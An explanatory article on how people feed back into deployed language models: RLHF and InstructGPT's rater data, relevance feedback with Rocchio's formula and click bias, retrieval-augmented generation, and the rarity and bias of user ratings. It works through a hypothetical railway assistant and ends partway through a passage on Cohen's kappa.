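# Human feedback and human takeover in deployed language models, and whether they can cover the questions people ask

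## Where people enter the work of a deployed language model

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built on such models. A model is deployed once the public or a company's customers can ask it questions. The companies behind these products have people write and rate example answers, correct mistakes that users report and, in some services, answer customers in the model's place. Engineers use the term "human in the loop" when people judge, correct or replace a system's outputs while it is being built or used.

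The practice of involving people in a language system's work is older than chatbots. In *Putting Humans in the Natural Language Processing Loop*, Wang, Choi and colleagues (2021) surveyed twenty systems for tasks such as sorting documents and translating, and already distinguished people who step in during training from those who step in after release.

### How a model produces an answer

The model handles text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. Given a question and whatever part of the answer already exists, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the answer and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a question *x* is therefore a product of many small steps:

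$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

*Bridging the Gap* (Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, 2023), a survey of human feedback, describes two broad ways to choose a language model's output. The software can search for the most likely sequence of tokens, or it can sample, which means drawing tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. Chat products generally sample, so two people who type the same question can get different answers from the same model.

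For example, if a model answers a certain question correctly 70% of the time, a tester who asks it five times has a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of seeing only correct answers. For the same reason, one good reply after a complaint is weak evidence that anyone fixed the problem.

The probabilities come from the model's weights, billions of numbers set during training. The model uses these weights to answer a question, but answering does not change them. If a user objects to an error mid-conversation, the objection becomes part of the text the model predicts from, and the next reply may improve. In a new conversation, the same error is as likely as before, unless the product saves notes and adds them to later conversations. The weights change when the company trains a new version and replaces the old one.

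Companies could in principle update a model after every complaint. Wang and colleagues call this online updating, while offline updating waits for a large batch of feedback. They judged offline updating more robust for dialogue systems, because users' feedback can be misleading and a direct update takes it at face value. Leaving the model unchanged between updates also gives engineers a fixed version to test. Replies also depend on the system prompt, which Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised into September 2026) describes as a block of instructions that the operator places before the conversation, sometimes to patch a behaviour. So when an answer differs from last month's, the cause may be chance, new weights or new instructions, and a user cannot tell which from the answer.

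### One wrong answer, three kinds of human work

In a hypothetical example, a parent asks a railway's online assistant whether a five-year-old needs a ticket. The railway lets children under six travel free, but the model replies that every passenger must have a ticket.

In human takeover, a clerk watching the exchange could step in and type the right answer while the parent waits. This works within minutes but corrects only that answer. The model stays the same, so it is just as likely to give the next parent who asks a wrong answer.

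Suppose no clerk is watching, and the parent clicks the thumbs-down button and adds a note that the railway's own website contradicts the answer. Some days later, an employee reads the complaint, checks the fare rules, and either adds the rule to the documents the model uses or puts a corrected answer into the next batch of training data. This correction from use can help later passengers if the fix holds, but it doesn't help the parent who complained, who has probably already bought the ticket.

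Human judgements used for training affect a model's answers less directly. Companies pay raters to judge, compare or rewrite outputs, and these raters look at pairs of answers to thousands of questions. In one pair, one answer might be a confident guess and the other might cite the operator's rule. If raters keep choosing the second kind, the next version of the model will tend to give more answers like it. This may improve its answer to the railway question even if no rater ever saw a question about trains. It may also have no effect on that answer or make it worse, since a rater who has never read the fare rules could well prefer a fluent mistake.

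The same piece of work can fill two roles, as when the clerk's typed reply becomes a training example. Evidence for one role is still not evidence for another. It is well documented that OpenAI paid raters, but this doesn't support the claim that people wrote GPT-3's answers, which is a claim about takeover.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback, step by step

The best-known method for using raters' judgements to produce a new version of a model is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts from a base model, a network that has only learned to continue text. Lambert gives the example of a base model that is asked "What is the capital of France?" and may respond with further quiz questions about Germany and Italy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the RLHF procedure that became standard.

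In supervised fine-tuning, raters write good answers, called demonstrations, to a set of prompts (a prompt is the text a user submits), and engineers train the base model to imitate these answers. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but now on examples of an assistant answering.

**Comparisons.** The tuned model then produces several answers to one prompt, and a rater ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues showed raters four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of *K* answers contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt yielded 6 to 36 comparisons.

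**The reward model.** A second network learns to predict those choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward *r*. Where raters preferred answer *y_w* to answer *y_l*, training lowers this loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\; E\, \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *E* is the average over the data, and the fraction keeps a prompt with many pairs from outweighing one with few. The function σ turns the gap between two scores into a probability that a rater prefers the first answer. If the preferred answer scores one point higher, that probability is 0.73 and the pair adds 0.31 to the loss before averaging. If it scores one point lower, the probability is 0.27 and the pair adds 1.31. Because the loss depends only on the gap, a reward of 2 has no meaning by itself, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted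 the scale so that their raters' own demonstrations averaged zero.

**Reinforcement learning.** No rater takes part in the last step. The model samples an answer to a new prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (proximal policy optimization, or PPO) adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The danger is that the reward model only approximates the raters, and hard optimisation will find text that it overrates. Hence a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The quantity to maximise is

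$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, π_start is the probability under the supervised model, and β sets the price of drifting. With invented figures: let β be 0.1, and let one answer earn a reward of 1.5 but have become twenty times likelier than it was at the start. The penalty is 0.1 × log 20, about 0.3, which leaves 1.2. An answer with a reward of 1.3 and an unchanged probability keeps all of it and comes out ahead.

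### InstructGPT

OpenAI applied the recipe to versions of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion to 175 billion weights and named the results InstructGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors as raters through the freelance site Upwork and the data firm Scale AI. Researchers screened them on how well they flagged sensitive text, how closely their rankings matched the researchers' own, and how they answered delicate prompts. Most prompts for the later steps came from customers trying earlier versions, who saw a notice that OpenAI might train on what they typed. Raters had to write most of the early prompts because people seldom sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3.

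| Step | What raters supplied | Training prompts by raters | Training prompts by customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | A written answer | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 |
| Comparisons | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 |
| Reinforcement learning | Nothing | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 |

The raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points). Most comparisons had only one rater, to save money, so a second rater might have reversed a good part of the recorded choices. This disagreement also limits the reward model, which was 72.4% accurate at predicting the choices of raters whose data it had trained on.

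On prompts from customers not represented in the training data, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to the GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (± 3 points). When GPT-3 was given a few worked examples in the prompt, they still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time (± 4). Raters also preferred the 1.3-billion-weight InstructGPT to the GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only what the source text contains, the rate of invented material fell from 41% to 21%. Bias did not improve. Scores dropped on several standard reading and translation tests, but mixing some of the original training text back in recovered most of the loss. The training used under 2% of the computing that GPT-3 had taken.

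Ouyang and colleagues checked whether the results reflected only the tastes of the 40 original raters by hiring a second group who had produced no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, and its members agreed with one another 77.3% of the time (± 1.3). The researchers also split the original raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the fifth group's preferences with 69.6% accuracy, less than three points below their accuracy on the groups they were trained on. These results rule out the crudest kind of overfitting to the original raters. But the second group came from the same two vendors, and the customers who wrote the prompts did not rate the outputs themselves, so raters in both groups had to guess what those customers wanted.

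The tests on languages and code suggest more, but the evidence is much weaker. Although over 96% of the data was English, InstructGPT wrote a story about a time-travelling frog when asked in French, while GPT-3 produced more story prompts. InstructGPT also answered questions about computer code more reliably than GPT-3. However, the researchers chose these prompts to illustrate these abilities and did not count how often the model succeeded. They also noticed that InstructGPT often replied in English to instructions in other languages.

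### What has changed since

InstructGPT's figures are now out of date, and RLHF is no longer the whole of the work. Lambert treats it as one part of post-training, which covers everything done to a base model after its first long training. A newer part is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that in this method a program checks the outcome, for instance whether a mathematical answer matches the correct one or code passes its tests.

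Models now also do much of the writing and judging. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the full recipe for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI: supervised fine-tuning that includes synthetic examples, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The preference stage uses direct preference optimization, which trains on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model (*Large Language Models*, 2026). *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports where a quarter of a million of those pairs came from. In half of them, a large model wrote the preferred answer and a much smaller related model wrote the rejected one. A GPT model judged the other half. These pairs replace the human rankings used for InstructGPT with either a rule of thumb, that the larger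 model's answer is better, or a language model's judgment.

It is hard to establish how far the largest companies have gone the same way because, as Lambert notes, they no longer release full details. He describes many rounds of training for ChatGPT and Claude, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise presents production RLHF as a continuing process, with repeated updates to the preference data and the reward models. Liu and Qian (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*, still list human-annotated data alongside the AI-assisted and program-checked kinds. So people are still involved, but they make a smaller share of the individual judgements, at least in the open recipes. Checking programs also depend on people, because a program can test the railway's answer only after somebody has written down the fare rule.

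### Finite judgements, endless questions

InstructGPT's raters ranked answers to 33,207 training prompts. Even with 36 pairs of answers per prompt, that is fewer than 1.2 million comparisons. If a railway passenger's question has five parts that vary (the traveller, the route, the ticket, the day and the luggage), and each part has a hundred possibilities, there are ten billion possible questions. Forty raters working day and night, each judging one question a minute, would need about 475 years to cover them all.

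The calculation is invented and exaggerates the difficulty, since passengers will never ask most of those questions and a few rules settle most of the rest. The important measures are coverage, the share of questions people actually ask that existing corrections handle, and carry-over, the effect of a correction on other questions. RLHF is designed to rely on carry-over, and people rated none of the answers in its last step. Ouyang and colleagues said that having people supervise every task would be too expensive.

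The researchers' own examples show that training carried over unevenly. InstructGPT could follow an instruction in French, although French was rare in its training data. It failed on questions with a false premise, which were also rare. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. It also hedged on what happens to a pumpkin when a cannonball hits it. The researchers suspected the cause was their guidance to raters, which said to reward humility about uncertain things. If they were right, that guidance also made the model hedge on a question with an obvious answer.

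## Improving a search with relevance feedback

Search engines used human judgements decades before language models did. In relevance feedback, a searcher marks which results were useful, and the engine uses those marks to revise the same search and produce the next list of results. Searchers judge results for their own questions, whereas InstructGPT's raters had to guess what customers wanted.

The person types a query and the engine returns a ranked list. The person marks some results as relevant and perhaps others as irrelevant. The engine builds a new query from the old one and the marks, then searches again. The person can repeat this as long as new results turn up.

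Harman notes in *Relevance Feedback and Other Query Modification Techniques* that even with the best systems, users find a few relevant documents but almost never all of them. This is partly because searchers can't include terms in a query if they don't know the documents use them, though they can usually recognise a good document when they see one. Salton and Buckley (1990) therefore advised, in *Improving Retrieval Performance by Relevance Feedback*, treating the first search as a trial run.

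### Rocchio's formula

Joseph Rocchio set out the best-known method of relevance feedback in his 1966 Harvard dissertation. He worked with SMART, an experimental search system that Gerard Salton's group developed at Harvard and Cornell during the 1960s. SMART represents each document and query as a vector, a list with one number for each term. The number is the term's weight in that text, or zero if the term is absent. To score a document, SMART multiplies each term's weight in the query by its weight in the document and adds up the results.

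Rocchio's formula moves the query towards the documents marked relevant and away from those marked irrelevant:

$$q_{\text{new}} = a\,q_{\text{old}} + \frac{b}{|R|}\sum_{d \in R} d \;-\; \frac{c}{|N|}\sum_{d \in N} d$$

*R* is the set of documents marked relevant and *N* the set marked irrelevant. Dividing each sum by the number of documents in it gives an average document. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* set how much the old query and the two averages count.

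Take an invented example with three terms: jaguar, cat and car. A person interested in the animal types "jaguar", so the query is (1, 0, 0). The person marks a page containing "jaguar" and "cat", (1, 1, 0), as relevant and a page containing "jaguar" and "car", (1, 0, 1), as irrelevant. With weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.15, the new query is

$$(1,0,0) + 0.75\,(1,1,0) - 0.15\,(1,0,1) = (1.60,\ 0.75,\ -0.15)$$

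Search engines normally set a negative weight to zero, which leaves (1.60, 0.75, 0). Otherwise, a page about cars killing jaguars would score lower for mentioning cars.

| Page | Vector | Score, old query | Score, new query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 2.35 |
| Marked irrelevant | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 1.60 |
| Not yet seen, mentions only cats | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.75 |
| Not yet seen, mentions only cars | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

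The old query could not separate the two marked pages. The new one ranks the page about the animal first and also finds a page that never uses the word "jaguar". That page may be about big cats in South America or about house cats.

Salton and Buckley tested Rocchio's formula and eleven other feedback methods on six small collections, the largest with 12,684 documents. They assumed that a user had judged the top 15 results of each first search. They then removed those 15 documents, because ranking a document higher doesn't help a user who has already seen it. With a weight of 0.75 on the relevant documents and 0.25 on the irrelevant ones, Rocchio's formula raised average precision, the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, by 70% over five of the collections. The gain ranged from 19% to 156%, and collections with short queries tended to gain most. A simpler variant, which added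 the relevant documents without averaging them and subtracted only the highest-ranked irrelevant one, raised average precision by 87%.

These results are old and come from tiny collections. In 1990, Salton and Buckley observed that nobody had yet used the method on a large scale, apart from some special-purpose applications.

### When nobody marks the results

People seldom mark which results are relevant, and Qdrant, a company that makes vector search software, gives this as a reason its own feedback feature runs automatically. Pseudo-relevance feedback needs no marks. The search engine treats the first few results as relevant, puts them into a formula such as Rocchio's without the negative part, and searches again before showing the user anything.

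The assumption can make a bad search worse, a problem researchers call drift. If eight of the first ten results for "jaguar" are about cars, the revised query picks up words like "engine" and "dealer", and the second search returns even more results about cars. Another round would start from those results.

*ADORE* (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) includes a test of this blind method. The test starts with BM25, a standard formula for matching words, and adds RM3, a feedback method that blends the query's words with words from the top results. It measures nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents are near the top. Blind feedback lowered the average nDCG from 0.445 to 0.433 on five test collections from the BEIR benchmark, and from 0.170 to 0.150 on seven harder collections, where finding the right document takes some reasoning. The effect varied by subject,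 with scores rising for news (0.395 to 0.426) and falling for questions about personal finance and investing (0.236 to 0.192).

### Clicks as marks

Clicks are implicit feedback. A search engine can use them to estimate which results a user found relevant, without asking the user to do extra work. These estimates are unreliable, though, because people can only click on results they notice, and they notice the top of the list most. Because of this position bias, an engine that counts raw clicks will tend to rate whatever it already ranked first as the best result.

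*Examination* is the usual word for noticing a result. *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020) gives the standard model, in which a click requires the person both to examine a result and to consider it relevant. For a document *d* at rank *k*,

$$P(\text{click}) = P(\text{examined} \mid k) \times P(\text{relevant} \mid d)$$

*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) corrects for position by dividing each click by the chance that the person examined that rank. In an invented example, everyone examines the first result and one person in five examines the fifth. Over 1,000 searches, the first result gets 300 clicks and the fifth gets 100. The corrected counts are 300 ÷ 1 = 300 and 100 ÷ 0.2 = 500, so the fifth result was probably the better one.

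Engineers have to estimate those chances, for example by shuffling the results for some searches. If every document is equally likely to appear at every rank, differences in click rates between ranks come from position.

The correction makes estimates noisy for ranks that people rarely examine. In the example, one accidental click at rank five counts as much as five clicks at rank one. The correction also cannot help a result that nobody sees, and it assumes that people click only on results they judge relevant. If they click on the first result simply because they trust the engine's ranking, dividing by the chance of examination does not remove those extra clicks.

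Joachims and colleagues used corrected clicks to train a ranking function for later searches, and reported a substantial improvement on a working search engine. Corrected clicks can also revise a single query. *Embedding Surgery* (Amendola, Mallia and Perego, 2026) describes CoRocchio, a method that moves a query towards the documents people clicked on, weighting each document by how often people clicked on it and correcting for position.

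### Searching before a language model answers

Many products now use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Software searches for passages that seem relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt, and the language model writes its answer from the question and the passages. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Forgotten History or Test-of-Time?* that the main ideas of RAG are much older than the name. They trace its query expansion methods back to Rocchio's method, among others, and compare its overall design with question-answering systems of the early 2000s.

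If a parent asks the railway assistant about a five-year-old's ticket, the search might return one passage on penalty fares, which says that every passenger must have a ticket, and another on family travel. Marking the second passage as useful moves the next search towards rules about children, which gives the model better material to answer from. The parent may never see these passages, so an employee or, more practically, another model would have to mark them.

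Bigdeli and colleagues built a relevance feedback loop in which a language model writes several passages that might answer the question, and the search engine adds them to the query and searches. A model judge then grades each new result from 0 to 3, and the grades guide the next set of passages. The judge always grades against the person's original question rather than the rewritten one, so an early mistake does not become the standard for later rounds. The loop stops when every new result gets the top grade, when two rounds in a row bring few new results, or when it reaches a set limit. On the five BEIR collections where blind feedback had lowered the average score, this loop raised it from 0.445 to 0.554. The best earlier rewriting method in the comparison scored 0.535.

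**Query rewriting.** A language model can instead rewrite the query once without looking at any results, which takes less computation. This is not relevance feedback, and without feedback the query can drift off topic. *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (Kotte, 2026) tested this method on three BEIR collections. Retrieval got 9.0% worse on financial questions, did not change on scientific claims and got 5.1% better on COVID-19 research. The COVID-19 gain came from 50 queries and was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

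In one failure, a person asked about transferring stock into a retirement account, and the model changed "transfer" to "rollover". The relevant document used only "transfer", and the search score fell from perfect to zero. Rewriting helped when it replaced "2019-nCOV" with "COVID-19", the name most of the documents used. It is hard to know in advance whether a rewrite will help or hurt. Kotte tried to predict harmful rewrites and block them, but this did no better than leaving every query unchanged. The rewriter in the main tests was Ministral 8B, a small model from 2024, so the size of the loss may differ for newer models.

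**Feedback for vector search.** Many RAG systems use dense retrieval, in which a network called an embedding model turns each text into a vector of hundreds of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Rocchio's arithmetic still works, even though no single number stands for a word. The engine moves the query's vector towards those of the good passages, without having to change the stored passages or the embedding model. *Test-Time Optimization of Query Embeddings with Ranking Aware Reward Maximization* (2026) points out that operators can adapt searches this way even with another company's closed model, as long as they receive its vectors and control the search.

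How to combine the query with the feedback is still an open design question. *Directional Posterior Feedback Fusion for Query Reformulation in Dense Retrieval* (2026) treats it as no less important than where the feedback comes from. Qdrant leaves the query alone and changes the score of each candidate document. For one pair of already graded results, the score is

$$F = a \cdot \text{score} + \text{confidence}^{\,b} \cdot c \cdot \text{delta}$$

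Confidence is the gap between the two grades, and delta is how much more similar the candidate is to the better result than to the worse one. In Qdrant's example, the grades are 0.99 and 0.70, so confidence is 0.29. The candidate's similarities to the two results are 0.78 and 0.40, so delta is 0.38. If *a*, *b* and *c* were all 1, a candidate with an original score of 0.83 would rise to about 0.94.

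In Qdrant's own tests, the effect on the number of strong documents in the next ten results ranged from a 4% loss to a 39% gain, depending on the collection and the models. The model that gave the feedback also determined which documents counted as strong, so the tests measured how well the search had learned to match that model's judgments, which might differ from a user's.

### A 2026 experiment on who picks the passages

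Jedidi and Lin (2026) compared several sources of feedback in *A Systematic Study of Pseudo-Relevance Feedback with LLMs*, keeping the rest of the search the same. They used 13 BEIR collections and three search methods: BM25, the embedding model Contriever, and a version of Contriever trained further on labelled searches. Blind feedback used the top eight results. In a second condition, the language model Qwen3-14B graded the top ten results from 0 to 3, and the system kept those with the highest grade, up to eight. In a third, the same model wrote eight passages as if answering the question, and the system used those as feedback. The last condition put the results kept after grading first and filled any remaining places with written passages.

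The scores below are nDCG on a scale of 0 to 100, and all come from searches that used Rocchio's formula without its negative part. For the two embedding models, the old query had a weight of 0.4 and the average of the feedback passages had a weight of 0.6.

| Source of feedback | BM25 | Contriever | Contriever, further trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5 | 30.4 | 40.4 |
| Top eight results, unchecked | 37.3 | 28.5 | 36.7 |
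| Results the model graded highest | 43.0 | 35.6 | 42.5 |
| Passages the model wrote | 44.5 | 37.1 | 43.4 |
| Graded results plus written passages | 45.2 | 39.5 | 44.6 |

Blind feedback slightly improved the word search and made both vector searches worse. A plain average of the query and the top eight results hurt Contriever even more, lowering its score to 26.1. Checking the results first turned the loss into a gain of about five points for Contriever and two for its further-trained version. This is good evidence that the choice of passages matters, and that a search system should not use its top results as feedback without checking them.

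Invented passages beat real ones partly because the model always wrote eight passages but sometimes found only one or two good results. When Jedidi and Lin limited it to as many passages as the graded results supplied, the two sources tied at 35.6 on Contriever. Real passages also overtook invented ones in BM25 searches once the model had graded more than about 40 candidates, but grading that many slowed the search.

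No person marked anything in this experiment, so it does not show what a searcher's own marks would add. It also measured the ranking of documents, not the answers a language model would write from them. *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?* (2025) proposes measuring how much an answer improves when the retrieved passages are in the prompt. A better ranking may not improve the answer if the model could already answer correctly without the passages, or if it does not use the passage that matters.

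### Problems that better searching cannot fix

Suppose the railway never put its rule about children under six into the collection. Marks can move the search towards family tickets or school trips, but they cannot retrieve a document that isn't there. Jedidi and Lin's selection rule keeps the passages with the highest grade in the batch, so if all ten results were graded zero, it would still pass irrelevant passages to the formula. A stricter system could discard anything below a certain grade and show the parent a message that no rule was found, but someone would still have to add the missing document.

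Relevance feedback also improves only the current search. When the next parent asks the same question, the engine starts again from that parent's words, unless it has saved the earlier marks. Amendola and colleagues make the change last by adjusting the documents' stored vectors instead of the query. They tested this with simulated clicks, but their simulated users examined all of the top 20 results equally, so the test does not show how position bias would affect the stored vectors.

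Relevance feedback doesn't change the language model. If the search gives the model the passage "children under six travel free" and the model's answer to the parent is still to buy a ticket, the search has worked, and marking more passages won't change the weights that produced the answer.

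## Collecting feedback from users

The railway can't fix a wrong answer from the assistant until someone there learns of it, and users are the easiest source of that information. They may give explicit feedback, which is a deliberate judgement such as a thumbs-down or a written correction. They also give implicit feedback through their behaviour, for example by rephrasing a question, much as people using a search engine do when they click on results.

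### Buttons, choices and corrections

**Thumbs.** A thumbs-down shows the company that someone disliked an answer, but not whether the answer was wrong, too long or merely unwelcome. Few people rate answers. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied a coding assistant that Google's developers use. Over nine weeks, a sample of 372 developers sent about 36,000 messages and rated about 200 answers, or 0.6%. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, counted 65 dislikes in 40,000 sessions with a popular Chinese assistant, or 0.16%.

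Nam and colleagues attribute the low rate to a lack of motivation, since rating an answer interrupts the user's work. People will judge answers if someone asks them to. In a trial described in *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), the 11 participants had agreed to give feedback and submitted 96 reports over 111 conversations.

The people who click are not a random sample. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that 75.7% of the ratings Claude users gave in October 2024 were thumbs-up, but notes that these users chose to take part and may differ from the rest. At Google, a model checked developers' messages for signs of approval or annoyance, and negative messages outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one. The two products differ, but the contrast suggests that a satisfaction score depends heavily on whether the company takes it from ratings or from messages.

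**Side-by-side choices.** Some products show two answers and ask the user which is better. This produces the same kind of data as the rankings used to train InstructGPT, but from the person who asked the question. The choice doesn't show whether either answer is right, and a parent asking about a fare might pick the clearer of two wrong answers. How often users choose depends on how often the company offers a choice, so the rate in one product is a poor guide to the rate in another.

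The best-known public source is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, point out that people go there to test models, and that its conversations include more odd cases and badly defined tasks. People who need a quick answer, such as a parent about to board a train, are unlikely to vote there.

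A written correction, such as "No, under-sixes travel free", is much more useful than a click because it contains the right answer. Such corrections are also rare. Hong and colleagues found 199 complaints in their 40,000 sessions, and some of those offered no correction. Users usually ask because they don't know the answer, so they can't correct a wrong one.

**Edits.** If a model drafts an email in the same product that sends it, the software can compare the draft with the version the user sent. A changed date shows exactly where the user disagreed, but a new paragraph may only mean that the user thought of something else to say. Companies can't see edits that users make after copying the draft into another program. Edits also don't provide feedback on answers to questions, such as a parent's question about a fare, because the user has no draft to edit.

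### What users do next

A person who asks the same thing again probably didn't get what they wanted. Hong and colleagues searched for messages that closely resembled the user's previous one or matched set phrases of dissatisfaction, and had a model check the matches. They also counted "skims", where the user replied too quickly to have read the answer. The cutoff was 0.15 seconds per character of the answer, up to a maximum of 30 seconds.

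| Signal | Count in 40,000 sessions | Per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated request | 10,337 | 258 |
| Rephrased request | 4,773 | 119 |
| Skim | 756 | 19 |
| Complaint | 199 | 5 |
| Dismissal | 187 | 5 |
| Thumbs-down | 65 | 1.6 |

Users repeated a request 159 times for every thumbs-down they gave. But repeats are harder to interpret than thumbs-downs, particularly in a product that also offers role-play, where someone may repeat a request because they want a second version. The logs came only from users who had agreed to share them.

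Nam and colleagues instead inferred feedback from the sentiment of the developer's next message. A language model found a positive or negative signal in about 8% of the developers' messages, about 13 times the rate of thumbs ratings. Its labels matched human labels 75% of the time in a check of 50 messages per category. The method can't assess the last answer in a conversation because no message follows it, so it can't be used at all on the third of conversations in which the developer sent only one message.

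**Abandonment.** Leaving is the most common reaction and the least informative. A parent who asks about a fare may close the window because the answer was right or because they believed a wrong one. Satisfied users often leave without saying thanks, and *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages. Abandonment is more informative when it follows a complaint. In a sample of 2,000 complaints, Hong and colleagues found that over 83% of conversations ended immediately after a poor reply to the complaint.

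### How errors stay hidden

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model gives 1,000,000 answers and 10% of them are wrong. Users notice 40% of the wrong answers, and 2% of those who notice press thumbs-down. Users also press thumbs-down on 0.1% of the correct answers, perhaps because they disliked the fare or misread the reply.

| What happened | Number of answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong, and the user did not notice | 60,000 |
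| Wrong, and the user noticed but did not click | 39,200 |
| Wrong, and the user pressed thumbs-down | 800 |
| Good, and the user pressed thumbs-down | 900 |
| Good, with no thumbs-down | 899,100 |

The company receives 1,700 reports, of which 800 concern real errors. Those 800 cover 0.8% of the errors. False reports outnumber true ones, even though the rate of false reports is very low, because there are nine times as many good answers as wrong ones.

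Suppose the next version makes just as many errors but words them more convincingly, so that users notice only 20% of them. True reports fall to 400, and total reports fall by 24% to 1,300, although the model is no more accurate.

More traffic does not solve this, because ten million answers would bring 8,000 true reports and still leave 600,000 errors unnoticed. Rephrasing and written corrections don't reveal those errors either, because users have to suspect a mistake first. Nam and colleagues make the same point about their own measure, noting that a developer may be annoyed by a correct answer or pleased with a subtly wrong one. To find the errors that users miss, someone has to check answers that nobody complained about.

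### Finding feedback in ordinary conversation

Because people type far more than they click, researchers have tried to extract feedback from saved conversations. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to search WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, for nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as pointing out a factual error. GPT-4 found feedback in about 12.8% of the 148,715 conversations with more than one exchange, with dissatisfaction in 13,582 and satisfaction in 5,447.

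The researchers turned the complaints into pairs of answers, in which the answer that drew the complaint was the rejected one. GPT-4 summarised what the user seemed to want and followed that summary to write the preferred answer. This produced 20,281 pairs, and small models trained on them improved on several tests. However, the users supplied only the complaints and never saw the new answers. The method also favours the views of unhappy users, since they give more feedback.

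These results are from 2024, and the 12.8% depends on what counts as feedback. Liu and colleagues also used WildChat, but they read 34 conversations by hand and labelled every user message after the first. In 30 of the 34, the second message contained feedback. Their definition includes rephrased requests and requests for missing detail, such as asking the model to label an axis on a chart. Their automatic detector, which used GPT-4o-mini, caught only 36% of the feedback labelled by hand. GPT-4 may therefore have missed a good deal of feedback in WildFeedback, but a broad definition also counts many ordinary follow-up requests as criticism.

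### Is this feedback useful?

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) describes extracting over 170,000 pieces of feedback from conversations and reports that training on them helped. Liu and colleagues were more doubtful. They took 1,000 exchanges with negative feedback from each of two collections, WildChat and LMSYS, which holds Chatbot Arena conversations. GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most in the logs, wrote two new answers to each question, one from the question alone and one after also seeing the original answer and the user's complaint.

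A reward model then compared the two answers. On LMSYS, the answer written with the complaint won 48% of the time when the reward model was also given the complaint, and 19% when it was not. The 19% is not very surprising, since if a user asks about fares and then complains that the answer left out luggage, a reply that dwells on luggage will look off topic when judged against the first question alone. The 48% is harder to dismiss, because the reward model had the complaint and still did not favor the answer written with it.

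Using the complaints in training also gave mixed results. Compared with training on the answers written from the question alone, it helped in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, which has short questions, but hurt in all four on WildBench, which has longer and harder ones. Praise was also unreliable because some users praised the model for complying with requests it should have refused.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, the three researchers behind the 2024 work, replied in September 2026. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, they argue that the feedback works and that the model judges fail to recognise the improvement. For their first experiment, they took answers to 500 difficult questions and had a model insert four kinds of error, for example by swapping a name or deleting a vital step, which gave 2,000 flawed answers. A large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and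 a small one, Qwen3-8B, revised each answer with and without simulated feedback. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then checked whether the error was gone.

They also varied how much the feedback revealed, and used fewer questions for the two vaguer kinds. The table shows the share of errors repaired.

| What the feedback said | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no feedback) | 86.3% | 49.2% |
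| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

A thumbs-down carries roughly the information in the second row, and a written correction carries roughly the information in the last row. The large model could fix most of these errors without help, so it gained less from feedback.

The second experiment used 1,000 pieces of negative feedback from real conversations. Feedback raised the rate of repair from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. These figures are much less certain because nobody had planted the errors, so the judge could only assess whether the new answer did what the user had asked. A model that has read the complaint has an advantage on that test, and would pass it even by giving in to a user who was wrong.

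People who checked the judge's verdicts often disagreed with them. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

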